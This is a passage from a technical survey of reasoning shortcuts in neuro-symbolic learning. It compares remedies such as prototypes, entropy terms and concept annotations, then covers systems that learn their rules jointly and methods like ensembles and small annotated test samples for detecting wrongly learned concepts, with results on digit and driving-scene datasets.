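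Abductive Learning's pseudo-labels can also serve as a remedy, but in its usual form the method is no safer than the others. It trains on the explanation closest to the network's current prediction, which preserves early mistakes. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests, standard Abductive Learning had a concept F1 score of 3% on MNIST-EvenOdd. Yang and colleagues showed that the risk of a shortcut falls if the distance between explanation and prediction is always set to zero, so that every explanation that fits the label counts as equally close. For a label of 2, the pair (0, 2) then has the same standing as (1, 1), whatever the network predicts, although the chosen explanation may still be wrong.

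### Combining remedies

The table gives Andolfi and Giunchiglia's concept F1 scores on MNIST-EvenOdd, in percent, for each remedy they tested and for combinations:

| Added to standard training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Annotations for 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 9 | 1 | 61 |
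| Reconstruction and annotations | 1 | 46 | 10 |
| Entropy and annotations | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one example per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

DeepProbLog scored 1% with either the entropy term or the annotations alone, and 96% with both. The theory of shortcuts can't explain this, because annotating 4 and 9 already excludes every wrong map. A plausible explanation is that the annotations make the intended map the only perfect solution, while the entropy term keeps the network from settling early on a few digits, as a similar penalty did in Manhaeve and colleagues' experiment with true equations. However, the combination didn't work for the Semantic Loss, and an engineer couldn't have known this in advance.

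### A few labelled prototypes

The last row of the table is Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method. It borrows *prototypical networks* from research on learning from very few examples. The network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. The prototype $\mu_c$ of a concept value $c$ is the average embedding of its labelled examples, and a new image with embedding $z$ gets its probabilities from its distances to the prototypes:

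$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2)}$$

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for the digit 3 and 3 from the prototype for the digit 8, and the other prototypes are far away, the image is a 3 with probability 0.88. The reasoner then uses these probabilities as usual. Training alternates between classifying the labelled examples and fitting the labels on the final decision.

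With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4% to 96%, and its collapse score fell from 0.67 to zero. On Kand-Logic, with one example per concept, its F1 rose from 25% to 94%.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the gain to the gradient. They prove that the push on an embedding depends both on the rules and on how close the embedding is to each prototype, and they argue that this doesn't happen in a standard network. But the formula they derive also holds for an ordinary softmax layer. Expanding the squared distance gives

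$$-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 2\mu_c \cdot z - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 - \lVert z\rVert^2$$

and the last term is the same for every concept, so it cancels. What remains is a standard linear layer with the weights $2\mu_c$. The real difference seems to be that a standard layer can change its weights freely, so that its output for "4" drifts to some other digit, while a prototype always stays at the average position of the labelled 4s.

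Comparisons with other uses of the same annotations give a sense of how much the prototypes themselves contribute. In one, the researchers first trained a standard network on the labelled examples, together with rotated, shifted and distorted copies, and then continued with the labels alone. In another, they returned to the labelled examples before every pass through the training data. The table gives concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd:

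| Use of the ten labelled images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on them once, at the start | 55% | 42% | 39% |
| Returning to them before every pass | 81% | 94% | 19% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Prototypes are the only option that works with all three methods. On Kand-Logic, however, DeepProbLog already reached 91% after training on the examples once at the start, so prototypes added only three points.

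On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog without annotations predicted the yes-or-no label with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. This baseline therefore wasn't a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, where a network predicts the labels correctly using the wrong concepts. With prototypes, accuracy was 99%, so the annotated examples helped the network learn the task as well as match its concepts to the right names.

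Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as annotating every occurrence. The proof assumes that all images of the same digit lie closest to the same prototype, and that different digits have different prototypes. This assumption already rules out merging two digits or splitting one, so the labelled examples only determine which prototype represents which digit. A flexible network need not satisfy the assumption, since it could place the one labelled 4 correctly and all the other 4s next to the prototype for 9.

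### Prototypes on street scenes

Street scenes are where the assumption looks weakest, since a single frame contains many objects, and frames with a pedestrian may have little else in common. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used 126 annotated frames with 21 concepts each, which comes to 2,646 yes-or-no judgements. They compared DeepProbLog with prototypes, DeepProbLog without annotations, and a version that simply added the annotated frames to ordinary training:

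| | Concept F1 | Collapse | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% | 0.82 | 77% |
| Annotated frames in ordinary training | 11% | 0.51 | 76% |
| Prototypes | 16% | 0.35 | 63% |

Andolfi and Giunchiglia count this as a success, because concept F1 doubled and the collapse score fell by more than half. Marconato and colleagues mark the method as failing to remove all shortcuts on this dataset, and they give ordinary concept supervision the same mark. The numbers support the more cautious reading. A concept F1 of 16% is too low for anyone to trust an explanation, its standard deviation is 15 points, and the system paid for the improvement with 14 points of accuracy on the driving decision. (The 8% for labels only is far below the 39% that Marconato and colleagues measured on the same dataset in 2023, so the two experiments must differ in their networks or in how they average the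 score. Only comparisons within the table are safe.)

Prototypes had one advantage in the same experiments. The researchers kept the annotated frames fixed and increased the indirect supervision by adding frames with only action labels. As they did so, the concept score of standard DeepProbLog fell, while that of the prototype version held steady.

### Encoding the rules as a matrix

A July 2026 paper by Takemura and Inoue changes how the rules reach the network. Each rule becomes a row of a matrix $Q$, with ones in the columns of the statements it mentions. Every statement and its negation have separate columns, and the network supplies truth values between 0 and 1. To penalise broken rules, the program adds a statement $z$, which means "some rule is broken" and has a target value of zero. In the driving example, one could write a rule that makes $z$ true if the label is "go" and the network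 reports a pedestrian.

Multiplying the matrix by the truth values shows how far each rule's conditions hold. For $n$ conditions with truth values $w_1$ to $w_n$, the result is

$$\max\big(0,\; w_1 + \dots + w_n - (n-1)\big)$$

so the conditions hold fully only if every one has the value 1. The loss rises as $z$ moves away from zero.

The method did well on the missing 6, which the network has to learn from the rule about upside-down 9s. It recognised 92.3% of the 6s in the test set, while most of the other systems recognised none. Takemura and Inoue explain this by saying that their encoding forces each statement to be nearly true or nearly false. The formula suggests another explanation. Let $p$ be the probability that the rotated image is a 9 and $q$ the probability that the original is a 6. If the encoding of this rule follows the general formula, the violation is

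$$\max(0,\; p - q)$$

and the network can reduce it just as fast by raising $q$ as by lowering $p$. With the product formula used by probabilistic methods, lowering $p$ was the more effective step, and that imbalance drew the network towards never seeing a 9. The matrix encoding removes the imbalance but doesn't exclude the shortcut, since $p = 0$ still satisfies the rule. It doesn't force a decision either, because the violation is already zero when both probabilities are 0.3.

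Results were weaker in other tests. When 9 was the missing digit, the method recognised 65.6% of the 9s. On USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, it recognised 42.4% of the missing 6s and 19.4% of the missing 9s.

On MNIST-Half, the method classified 41.1% of the digits correctly with the original four sums, which is the accuracy expected from a shortcut. Adding 0 + 2 raised accuracy to 68.3%, adding 0 + 3 or 0 + 4 as well raised it to about 80%, and using all seven sums raised it to 99.5%. The first extra sum already makes the intended map the only one that fits, so the further improvement must come from easier training. NeurASP needed only the first extra sum.

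It isn't entirely clear how much information the constraints give the network on this task. In the worked example, the constraint for a sum of 5 specifies the digits 2 and 3 in that order. Read literally, this is a concept annotation and would rule out both shortcuts. The 41.1% result suggests that either the experiments used a looser version or training failed to find the solution. On full addition, where labels are enough, digit accuracy was 88.5% with the matrix encoding and 91.7% with ordinary multiplication of truth values, so the encoding's advantage seems to be specific to tasks with little information. All the tests used handwritten digits.

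### Concept labels from pretrained models

Concept annotations are useful but expensive, so a machine might supply them instead. A *vision-language model*, trained on very large collections of images and text, can answer questions about a picture, such as whether it contains a pedestrian. Its answers could serve as concept annotations, and several recent systems for concept-based explanation get their concepts from such models. In principle, these annotations exclude the same shortcuts as human ones.

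Marconato and colleagues warn that it can also add a lot of noise to training, citing Debole and colleagues (2025), and that such models can get even basic concepts wrong, citing Wüst and colleagues (2025). Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

The kind of error matters as much as the rate. If a model gave the wrong answer for a random 10% of frames, a network trained on enough answers could still learn the right concept, because the correct answer would be the most common one for every kind of frame. If the model instead missed every pedestrian partly behind a parked car, the network would learn to miss those pedestrians too.

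The driving labels can expose some of these errors. A frame labelled "go" can't contain a reason to stop, so an answer that reports a pedestrian there must be wrong, at least as the rule uses the word. A general-purpose model would probably give many such answers, since most pedestrians in these frames don't affect the car. But if a model reports a red light where there is only a pedestrian, the error goes undetected because the label is "stop" either way. Checking answers against the labels therefore finds the same errors that indirect supervision would have corrected anyway, and misses the ones for which the annotations were needed.

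### How little annotation is enough

In theory, very little annotation is enough when the rules connect the concepts. MNIST-EvenOdd needs annotations for two of the ten digits, or only one if something else prevents merging, because a classifier that reads 4 correctly can't swap it with 9. Engineers can calculate these numbers before training by adding the annotations to the constraints and counting the maps again. Choosing the examples carefully also helps, for instance by annotating those the system is least certain about.

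Training tends to need more. On Kand-Logic, examples of red and yellow should settle the name of blue by elimination if the network keeps the three colours apart. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one concept value without any example, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 94% to 65%, and with two missing it fell to 42%. (The method places a missing prototype at random near the average of the known ones, and training has to move images towards it from there.)

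It seems fairest to call training with this kind of help a mixture of direct and indirect supervision. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the ten labelled images are fewer than 0.1% of the 13,440 images in the training pairs, so nearly all the training signal still comes from the sums. But with the sums alone, the concept score was 4%. The annotations show which of several equally good solutions has the intended names, which the sums cannot do. This is close to the experiments of Chang and colleagues, in which ten annotated examples made thousands of yes-or-no labels useful.

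The remedies without annotations keep the supervision indirect, but they too rely on knowledge about the task, such as where one object ends and the next begins, or that all ten digits are about equally common. This knowledge is easy to obtain and mostly correct for digits, but nobody has yet found a small amount of help that is enough for street scenes. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiment, most of the concepts remained unlearned with 2,646 judgements, and in the 2023 experiments many errors remained even with the full set of annotations.

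## When the rules are learned too

Everything so far assumed that someone had written the rules. For many tasks nobody knows the rules, so several research groups have built systems that learn concepts and rules together from the same labels. One such system, SATNet, failed on Sudoku when its labels no longer revealed the digits. Researchers report much better results for three later systems.

### Taking turns between the network and the rules

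Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, introduced the Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner (NSIL). It pairs a neural network with a *symbolic learner*, a program that searches for a short set of logical rules that fits given examples. Training goes as follows:

1. The symbolic learner picks initial rules. They only have to allow every label to come from at least one combination of concepts. The network starts with random parameters.
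2. The network trains on the whole dataset once, using these rules. As in DeepProbLog, the loss adds up the probabilities of all the explanations of each label.
3. The system checks how well the network and the rules predict the labels together, and turns the result into weighted examples. The symbolic learner then searches for new rules that fit these examples.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

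The weighted examples in step 3 are what connect the two halves. For each combination of concepts $Z$ and each label $y$, one example states that $Z$ gives $y$ and another states that it doesn't. Each carries a penalty $W(e)$ between 0 and 100, and the symbolic learner looks for the rules $H$ with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}(H) = |H| + \sum_{e \text{ contradicted by } H} W(e)$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the rules.

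Suppose a system is learning digit addition, and its current rules correctly derive a sum of 3 from the pair (1, 2) but also wrongly derive it from (0, 4) and (2, 3). The system misclassifies 95% of the inputs labelled 3. It divides this error rate among the three pairs, so each gets a penalty of 95/3, or about 32, if it still produces a 3 under the new rules. But the network also predicts (1, 2) on these inputs with 75% confidence, which creates a penalty of 75 for any rules under which 1 and 2 don't make 3, and cancels the penalty of 32 for that pair. The next set of rules will therefore tend to keep (1, 2) and drop the other two.

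The network's confidence comes from training with the old rules, so a wrong rule can help produce the evidence for keeping it. The error rates counteract this. When Cunnington and colleagues removed the weighted examples, the system settled on a less accurate solution in most cases where its first rules were wrong.

On digit addition, NSIL learned the rule that the result is the sum of the two digits, and its network classified 98.9% of single digits correctly. In a harder task, the label is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. NSIL learned exactly this rule, with a digit accuracy of 98.6%.

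Those results depend on what the engineers supplied. They specified in advance that the concepts were the digits 0 to 9, and they included addition, "even" and "plus nine" in the rule language. If the network swapped 3 and 8, no short rule in that language would give the right sums, so the vocabulary determines which digit each output stands for. However, adding the other arithmetic operations and the relations "plus one" to "plus eight" raised the training time on the second task from eight minutes to about 16 hours.

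A third task shows how much the vocabulary matters. Each example is a collection of sets whose elements are handwritten digits from 1 to 5, and the label records whether some set of at most two elements overlaps every set in the collection. Renaming the elements consistently never changes the label, and the rules that NSIL learned don't mention any particular element. Yet Cunnington and colleagues report 99.3% digit accuracy. The labels can't have determined which digit is which, so something else in the experiment must have, perhaps the ascending order of the elements within each set or a renaming step before scoring.

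### A table of symbols, and a rule for each input

Daniele, Campari and colleagues, in *Deep Symbolic Learning*, supply much less. Their system (DSL) stores the rule as a table with one entry for each combination of symbols, and the entries start out blank in the sense that they are learned weights. The symbols have no names either. For a pair of images, the network picks its most probable symbol for each image, and the system looks up the answer. Its confidence in the answer is the lowest confidence among the choices it made:

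$$t = \min(t_1, t_2, t_G)$$

with $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the two symbols and $t_G$ for the table entry. If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, training adjusts only the table entry, raising its confidence if the answer was right and lowering it if the answer was wrong. (Occasional random choices during training help the system to explore.)

DSL predicted 98.8% of sums correctly. It still reached 97.9% with a separate network for each image and 20 available symbols instead of ten. Daniele and colleagues then kept the digit network and learned a new table for subtraction from one example of each pair of digits. Accuracy was 98.1%, which would be impossible if the network had merged any digits that give different results in subtraction.

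The Deep Concept Reasoner, from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, writes a new rule for every input. Each concept has a truth value and an embedding, which is a longer list of numbers. From the embedding, two small networks determine whether the concept is relevant to a label and whether it should appear as it is or negated. The label's truth value is then

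$$\hat y = \min_i \max\{1 - r_i,\; \ell_i\}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of concept $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the truth value of the concept or its negation. For a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" marked as irrelevant. An irrelevant concept contributes a 1 and so can't change the minimum.

The final step uses only truth values, but the choice of rule uses the embeddings, which can hold more information. A network that had already recognised the fruit from the embeddings could pick a rule that happens to evaluate to true. The rule would be readable and correctly executed, but the network would have made its decision before choosing it.

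### What a free rule allows

Take a label $y$ that is true when two concepts $A$ and $B$ are both true. The stopping rule has this form if $y$ is "go", $A$ is "no red light" and $B$ is "no pedestrian".

A system that learns both the concepts and the rule might learn "not $A$" and "not $B$", with the rule that $y$ is true when both of these are false. Here, it would detect red lights and pedestrians, and go when it detects neither. This only renames the concepts and changes the rule to match, so no information is lost and the decision is right for every combination of $A$ and $B$.

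The system might also learn a single concept that equals $y$, with the rule "$y$ if that concept". Every decision is still right, and the rule is even shorter. But the concept is on whenever the car should go, so the explanation is only "the car went because it should go". Someone who read only the rule would not see this problem.

If one network takes the whole frame as input and the rule is fixed, 27 concept maps fit the labels. If the system can also learn any rule over its two concepts, 216 combinations of a map and a rule fit. Eight of these are harmless because they only reorder or negate the intended concepts (there are two orders, and each concept can be negated or not). The other 208 also get every label right, but reordering or negating their concepts does not recover the intended ones.

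If each detector receives only its own part of the scene, just four combinations fit, and all four are harmless. Each detector has to output its concept or the negation, because a constant output would make the label independent of that detector's input. Learning the concept that equals $y$ requires a network that receives both parts.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues call the harmful cases *joint reasoning shortcuts*. Write $\alpha$ for the concept map, as before, $\beta$ for the learned rule and $\beta^*$ for the true one. A system has the intended meanings if its concepts match the true ones in the sense defined earlier, up to a reordering ($P_\pi$) and a reversible renaming of values ($\psi$), and if the rule undoes both changes:

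$$\beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ that fits the labels perfectly. The concepts, the rule, or both can be wrong.

Their identifiability theorem extends the result for fixed rules. Under the same conditions on the reasoner and the data, if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every system that fits the labels perfectly has the intended meanings.

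Full digit addition meets the condition. Suppose a shared extractor gave 3 and 8 the same symbol. The learned table would then give the same answer for 3 + 3 and 8 + 8, but the sums are 6 and 16. The same argument applies to any two digits, so the extractor must keep all ten apart. That leaves $10!$ ways to assign the symbols, about 3.6 million, and for each of them exactly one table gives the right sums. Only one of these assignments fits when the rule of addition is fixed, but all of them fit when the table is learned, so the sums no longer determine which symbol stands for which digit.

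Predicting only whether the sum is odd is a different matter, since an extractor can then merge all the odd digits and all the even ones. For digits in the range 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues put the number of shortcuts at 64 with the rule given and about 100,000 with the rule learned. (A count by hand for the four digits 0 to 3 and a shared extractor gives 31 and 55,296, so their totals probably rest on slightly different assumptions, but the gap is about as large.)

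### The same systems on two tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems on both tasks, with each image processed separately. They matched the learned symbols to the digits as well as possible before scoring. To score a learned rule, they applied it to the *true* digits and compared the answers with the correct labels, so the extractor's mistakes don't count against it. The table gives F1 scores, and the collapse score for parity:

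| System | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: collapse | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| SENN, which also reconstructs its input | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

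(The concept bottleneck model had no concept annotations here.)

DSL recovers the digits and the addition table almost perfectly, but on parity it learns neither the digits nor the rule. Its parity scores, 0.07 for concepts and 0.80 for collapse, match those of the extractor that only separates odd digits from even ones. A system with that extractor uses four of its table's 100 entries and never trains the other 96, which explains why DSL's rule does no better than chance on the true digits.

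DeepProbLog scored 0.43 even with the correct rule, which shows that parity is a poor task for learning digit concepts. SENN merges hardly any digits, but its rule is no better than the others. On a third task, with pictures of two to four rendered objects, two systems that learned their rules scored 0.99 on labels and 0.01 on rules.

On parity, the usual remedies of reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning did not improve the concepts or the rule, even when combined, although contrastive learning did reduce collapse.

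### Right concepts with the wrong rule

Annotating the concepts does not guarantee that a system will learn the right rule, even if it recognizes the digits correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues tested annotation on a version of parity where the training pairs are both odd, both even, or odd followed by even, and the test pairs are even followed by odd. A system can subtract the second digit's parity from the first's. This gives the correct answers on the three kinds of training pair (0, 0 and 1), but −1 on the test pairs, where the answer should be 1.

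The results for a concept bottleneck model are:

| Annotation | Training kinds: labels | Training kinds: rule | New kind: labels | New kind: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

"Rule" annotation means training the reasoner directly on true concepts paired with their labels. With every concept annotated, the model scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of pair but only 0.40 on the new kind. Its rule scored even lower on the new kind, at 0.31, despite receiving the true digits. Concept labels train the extractor to recognize a 3, but they don't train the reasoner to handle combinations absent from the training data.

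Annotating both parts fixed the labels but only partly fixed the rule, whose score varied widely between runs (0.69 ± 0.27).

### Naming the concepts afterwards

A system like DSL produces symbols such as "s4", and someone has to find out what they stand for. To do this, Daniele and colleagues run the network on annotated images and build a confusion matrix. In their addition experiment, every row and every column has one large entry. They reorder the columns to put these entries on the diagonal and apply the same reordering to the learned table, which can then be read as an ordinary addition table with every entry correct.

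Matching the symbols to digits takes few annotations if the symbols correspond to the digits. For an extractor that is right 98.5% of the time, using one random example of each digit has about an 86% chance of matching all ten correctly. With three examples per digit and a majority vote, the chance is more than 99%.

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves guarantees for aligning learned variables with named concepts. Its framework first learns the variables without labels, then aligns them using a small annotated set. When the alignment is linear, the paper bounds the number of annotations needed. For a more flexible alignment, it proves only that the estimate becomes correct as the number of annotations grows. Both guarantees depend on the first stage having separated the underlying variables.

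Aligning symbols with digits one-to-one cannot recover the digits if the extractor has collapsed several of them into one symbol. For example, if it has one symbol for odd digits and one for even digits, the best matching might name them "3" and "8". The explanation for a 5 and a 2 would then refer to a 3 and an 8, and more annotations would not help because no better matching exists. The matching algorithm returns names whether or not the extractor has collapsed, so the names mean little without a check of how well they fit.

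### Rules that match the ground truth

Barbiero and colleagues claim that the Deep Concept Reasoner finds meaningful rules that match known ground truths even without concept supervision. They compare its rules with known ones on three tasks, but two of these used annotated concepts, so the evidence for the claim comes only from the third, digit addition. They also tested it on molecules without annotations, where the correct rules are unknown, so they could only check whether its rules mentioned chemical groups known to be harmful.

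The system predicted 97.4% of sums correctly, about as well as systems that were given the rules (97.2% to 98.0%). Barbiero and colleagues extracted 101 rules from 10,000 training examples. One of them is "the sum is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8". One rule wrongly makes 3 and 6 add up to 8, but it applied to only one example. The other 100 rules give the correct sums for all 100 possible pairs of digits.

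They had to match the network's outputs to the digits by hand before they could read the rules. They also had to fix a flaw in the embeddings that let the network encode a digit's identity in its full list of probabilities. They made the network output one digit per image and added a second predictor that used only the digit outputs.

With the loophole closed, a system that gets all the sums right has to distinguish the digits, and once these are named, each rule is just a pair of digits with its label. The rules do match the ground truth, but this follows from the accuracy on sums and from addition having no joint shortcuts. DSL also recovered the whole addition table, yet the same method scored 0.07 on concepts when the labels gave only the parity of the sum. Barbiero and colleagues report no test of their system on a task of that kind without concept annotations.

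## Detecting wrong concepts in a trained system

A network that has learned a reasoning shortcut gives the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data. A test set from the same source contains the same combinations, so the network passes that test too. If the shortcut swaps "red light" and "pedestrian", even checking the network's label for every possible frame would not reveal the error.

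*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* reports that DeepProbLog, trained on MNIST-Half, predicted 98% of the test sums correctly but only 43% of the digits. Training succeeded here, unlike in Takemura and Inoue's runs. If both orders of each training pair are equally common, 6 of every 14 images (42.9%) show a 0 or a 1, so the network had almost certainly learned one of the two shortcuts that misread every 2, 3 and 4. Its confidence in the sums stayed within about two percentage points of its accuracy on them, so checking confidence would not have revealed the problem.

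New combinations did expose the problem. Accuracy fell to 6% on the other sums of the digits 0 to 4. Both shortcuts get only 1 + 1 right out of the 18 ordered pairs missing from the training data, which is 5.6%. This test takes little work because it needs labels for new combinations but no concept annotations. However, it can't find a shortcut that also gives the right answers on the new combinations, such as flipping both bits in XOR. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that such errors surface only when a later task reuses the concepts.

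### Annotating a small test sample

The most direct check is to annotate the concepts in some test examples and count the extractor's errors. Suppose an engineer draws 100 images independently and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to 4.7%. As a rule of thumb, the limit for an error-free sample of $n$ images is $3/n$, which means that showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 images.

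Catching a shortcut usually takes far fewer examples, because a shortcut gets whole categories of input wrong. For example, the faulty "red light" detector also comes on for pedestrians. If 20% of frames again contain a pedestrian and no red light, twenty random frames will include at least one of these 99% of the time. If a digit classifier reads every 4 as a 5, one image of a 4 is enough to reveal the error.

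The 3% limit applies only to images drawn in the same way as the sample. A detector that is wrong about every cyclist at dusk can stay within this limit if such frames make up 3% of the footage. In a city where they make up 30%, the same detector is wrong at least 30% of the time. The sample can't test a combination that never occurs in the footage, such as a green light for the pole detector. The images must also be independent, and 100 consecutive frames from one video are closer to one case than to 100.

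Rare concepts need their own samples. If a concept occurs in fewer than 1% of frames, as three do in BDD-OIA, 100 random frames have at least a 37% chance of containing no example, and a detector that never predicts the concept would then make no errors on that sample. Annotating 100 frames that contain the concept and 100 that don't is better because it gives separate limits on the rates of missed and false detections.

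Combinations of objects are harder to cover because there are so many. If a shared extractor processes each object separately, a test on single digits covers every pair. A network that processes the whole frame could recognise pedestrians correctly except when a cyclist is also present, and only frames containing both would reveal the error.

### Comparing several trained networks

Without annotations, an engineer can train several extractors from different random starting values and compare their concepts on the same inputs. If one detects only a red light and another only a pedestrian in the same frame, at least one of them is wrong. If both also fit the labels, the engineer can't tell from the labels which one is wrong. Disagreement between networks that fit the labels almost perfectly therefore proves that the concepts are ambiguous. If the networks fit less well, the disagreement may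 come from ordinary mistakes.

Comparing several training runs works well on XOR. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, labelled by whether the two digits differ. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped 0 and 1. If each run is equally likely to reach either solution, five runs will all agree only one time in 16.

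Agreement between networks doesn't prove that their concepts are right, because training can favour the same shortcut every time. For example, several networks trained on Manhaeve and colleagues' true equations would probably all have classified every image as 0.

In Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes, one network may exchange red with blue while another exchanges red with yellow. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* treats shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry of the rules as the same failure, which an evaluation can count once. An engineer who wants to correct the names still needs to know which colours were exchanged.

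### An ensemble trained to disagree

The method called bears, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", trains a group of networks to disagree wherever the labels allow it. The networks learn one after another. For each example, the $t$-th network tries to maximise

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big)$$

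The first term rewards predicting the correct label. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new network's concept predictions are from the average of all the networks so far, including itself. The third rewards uncertainty within the new network. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights.

If two networks are both certain of their concepts, the divergence between them is zero when they agree and $\log 2$, about 0.69, when they disagree. For $t$ networks it cannot exceed $\log t$, while the penalty for a wrong label has no upper limit. With a moderate $\gamma_1$, disagreement therefore improves the training objective only where the label stays correct.

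The system then averages the networks' predictions. On MNIST-Half, an equal mixture of the three maps that fit the labels looks like this:

| True digit | Readings under the three maps | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 with certainty |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 with certainty |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | one third each |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | one third each |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | one third each |

Each network gets the training sums right, so averaging their predictions for whole pairs does too. The averaged prediction is uncertain only for the digits that the labels don't determine. (The paper's main text says that 0 is the only digit the shortcuts leave alone, while its appendix correctly adds 1. The difference may come from measuring uncertainty by predicted value. One shortcut reads 3 as 1, so the value 1 looks uncertain even though images of a 1 are not.)

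Including every map would be impossible for BDD-OIA, but two networks are enough to reveal an ambiguity if their readings of the concept differ. On MNIST-Half, any two of the three maps give different readings for 2, 3 and 4. The experiments used five networks for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

To measure whether confidence is justified, researchers use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

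$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B) - \mathrm{conf}(B)\big|$$

where $|B|$ is the number of predictions in group $B$ and $n$ the total. If a network is 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 60 right, the gap is 30 points. The table gives the ECE for concepts, with an ordinary ensemble of five networks for comparison:

| Task | Version | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
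|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | One network | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| MNIST-Half | Ordinary ensemble | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| MNIST-Half | bears | 37% | 38% | 36% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | One network | 81% | 82% | 64% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Ordinary ensemble | 69% | 77% | 32% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | bears | 25% | 34% | 11% |

The absolute values for MNIST-Half look doubtful, since a network that was always certain and 43% accurate would have an ECE of only 57%. The comparison between methods is more informative. The ordinary ensemble stayed almost as overconfident as a single network in most cases, so its members must have largely agreed on wrong readings. Checking those systems only by retraining them would therefore have given false reassurance.

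On BDD-OIA, bears reduced DeepProbLog's expected calibration error (ECE) for concepts from 84% to 58%. The reduction was larger when the paper grouped concepts by the action they support. For moving forward and stopping, ECE fell from 75% to 14%. The F1 score for actions fell slightly, from 72% to 70%. The system's confidence in a single concept is still unreliable, since confidence and accuracy differ by 58 points on average.

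The method doesn't correct the concepts. On MNIST-Half, digit accuracy stayed at 43%, but the system no longer assigns high confidence to its wrong readings. The method also takes longer to train. One batch took 0.073 seconds for the last of the five networks, compared with 0.011 seconds for ordinary DeepProbLog. The weights also need tuning, because the networks converge on a single shortcut if the weights are too small, and disagree but predict the labels badly if they are too large.

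### Choosing what to annotate

An engineer with a small annotation budget can spend it where the networks disagree. The BEARS paper tested this on a task with three pictures of three coloured shapes each. DeepProbLog started with ten annotated red squares, which were enough for it to predict the labels through a shortcut. In each round, the system then requested the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy,

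$$H = -\sum_{s,c} p(s,c \mid x)\,\log p(s,c \mid x)$$

where $s$ is the shape, $c$ the colour and $p$ the average over the networks. If half of them identify an object as a red square and half as a blue square, the entropy is $\log 2$, even if each network is certain.

Using bears to choose which objects to annotate raised concept accuracy above 90% after only 50 of the roughly 36,000 training objects were annotated. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the entropy of a single DeepProbLog network. A single network that has learned a shortcut is confident about nearly everything, so its entropy gives little information about which objects it misclassifies.

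### Why one ordinary network cannot express this uncertainty

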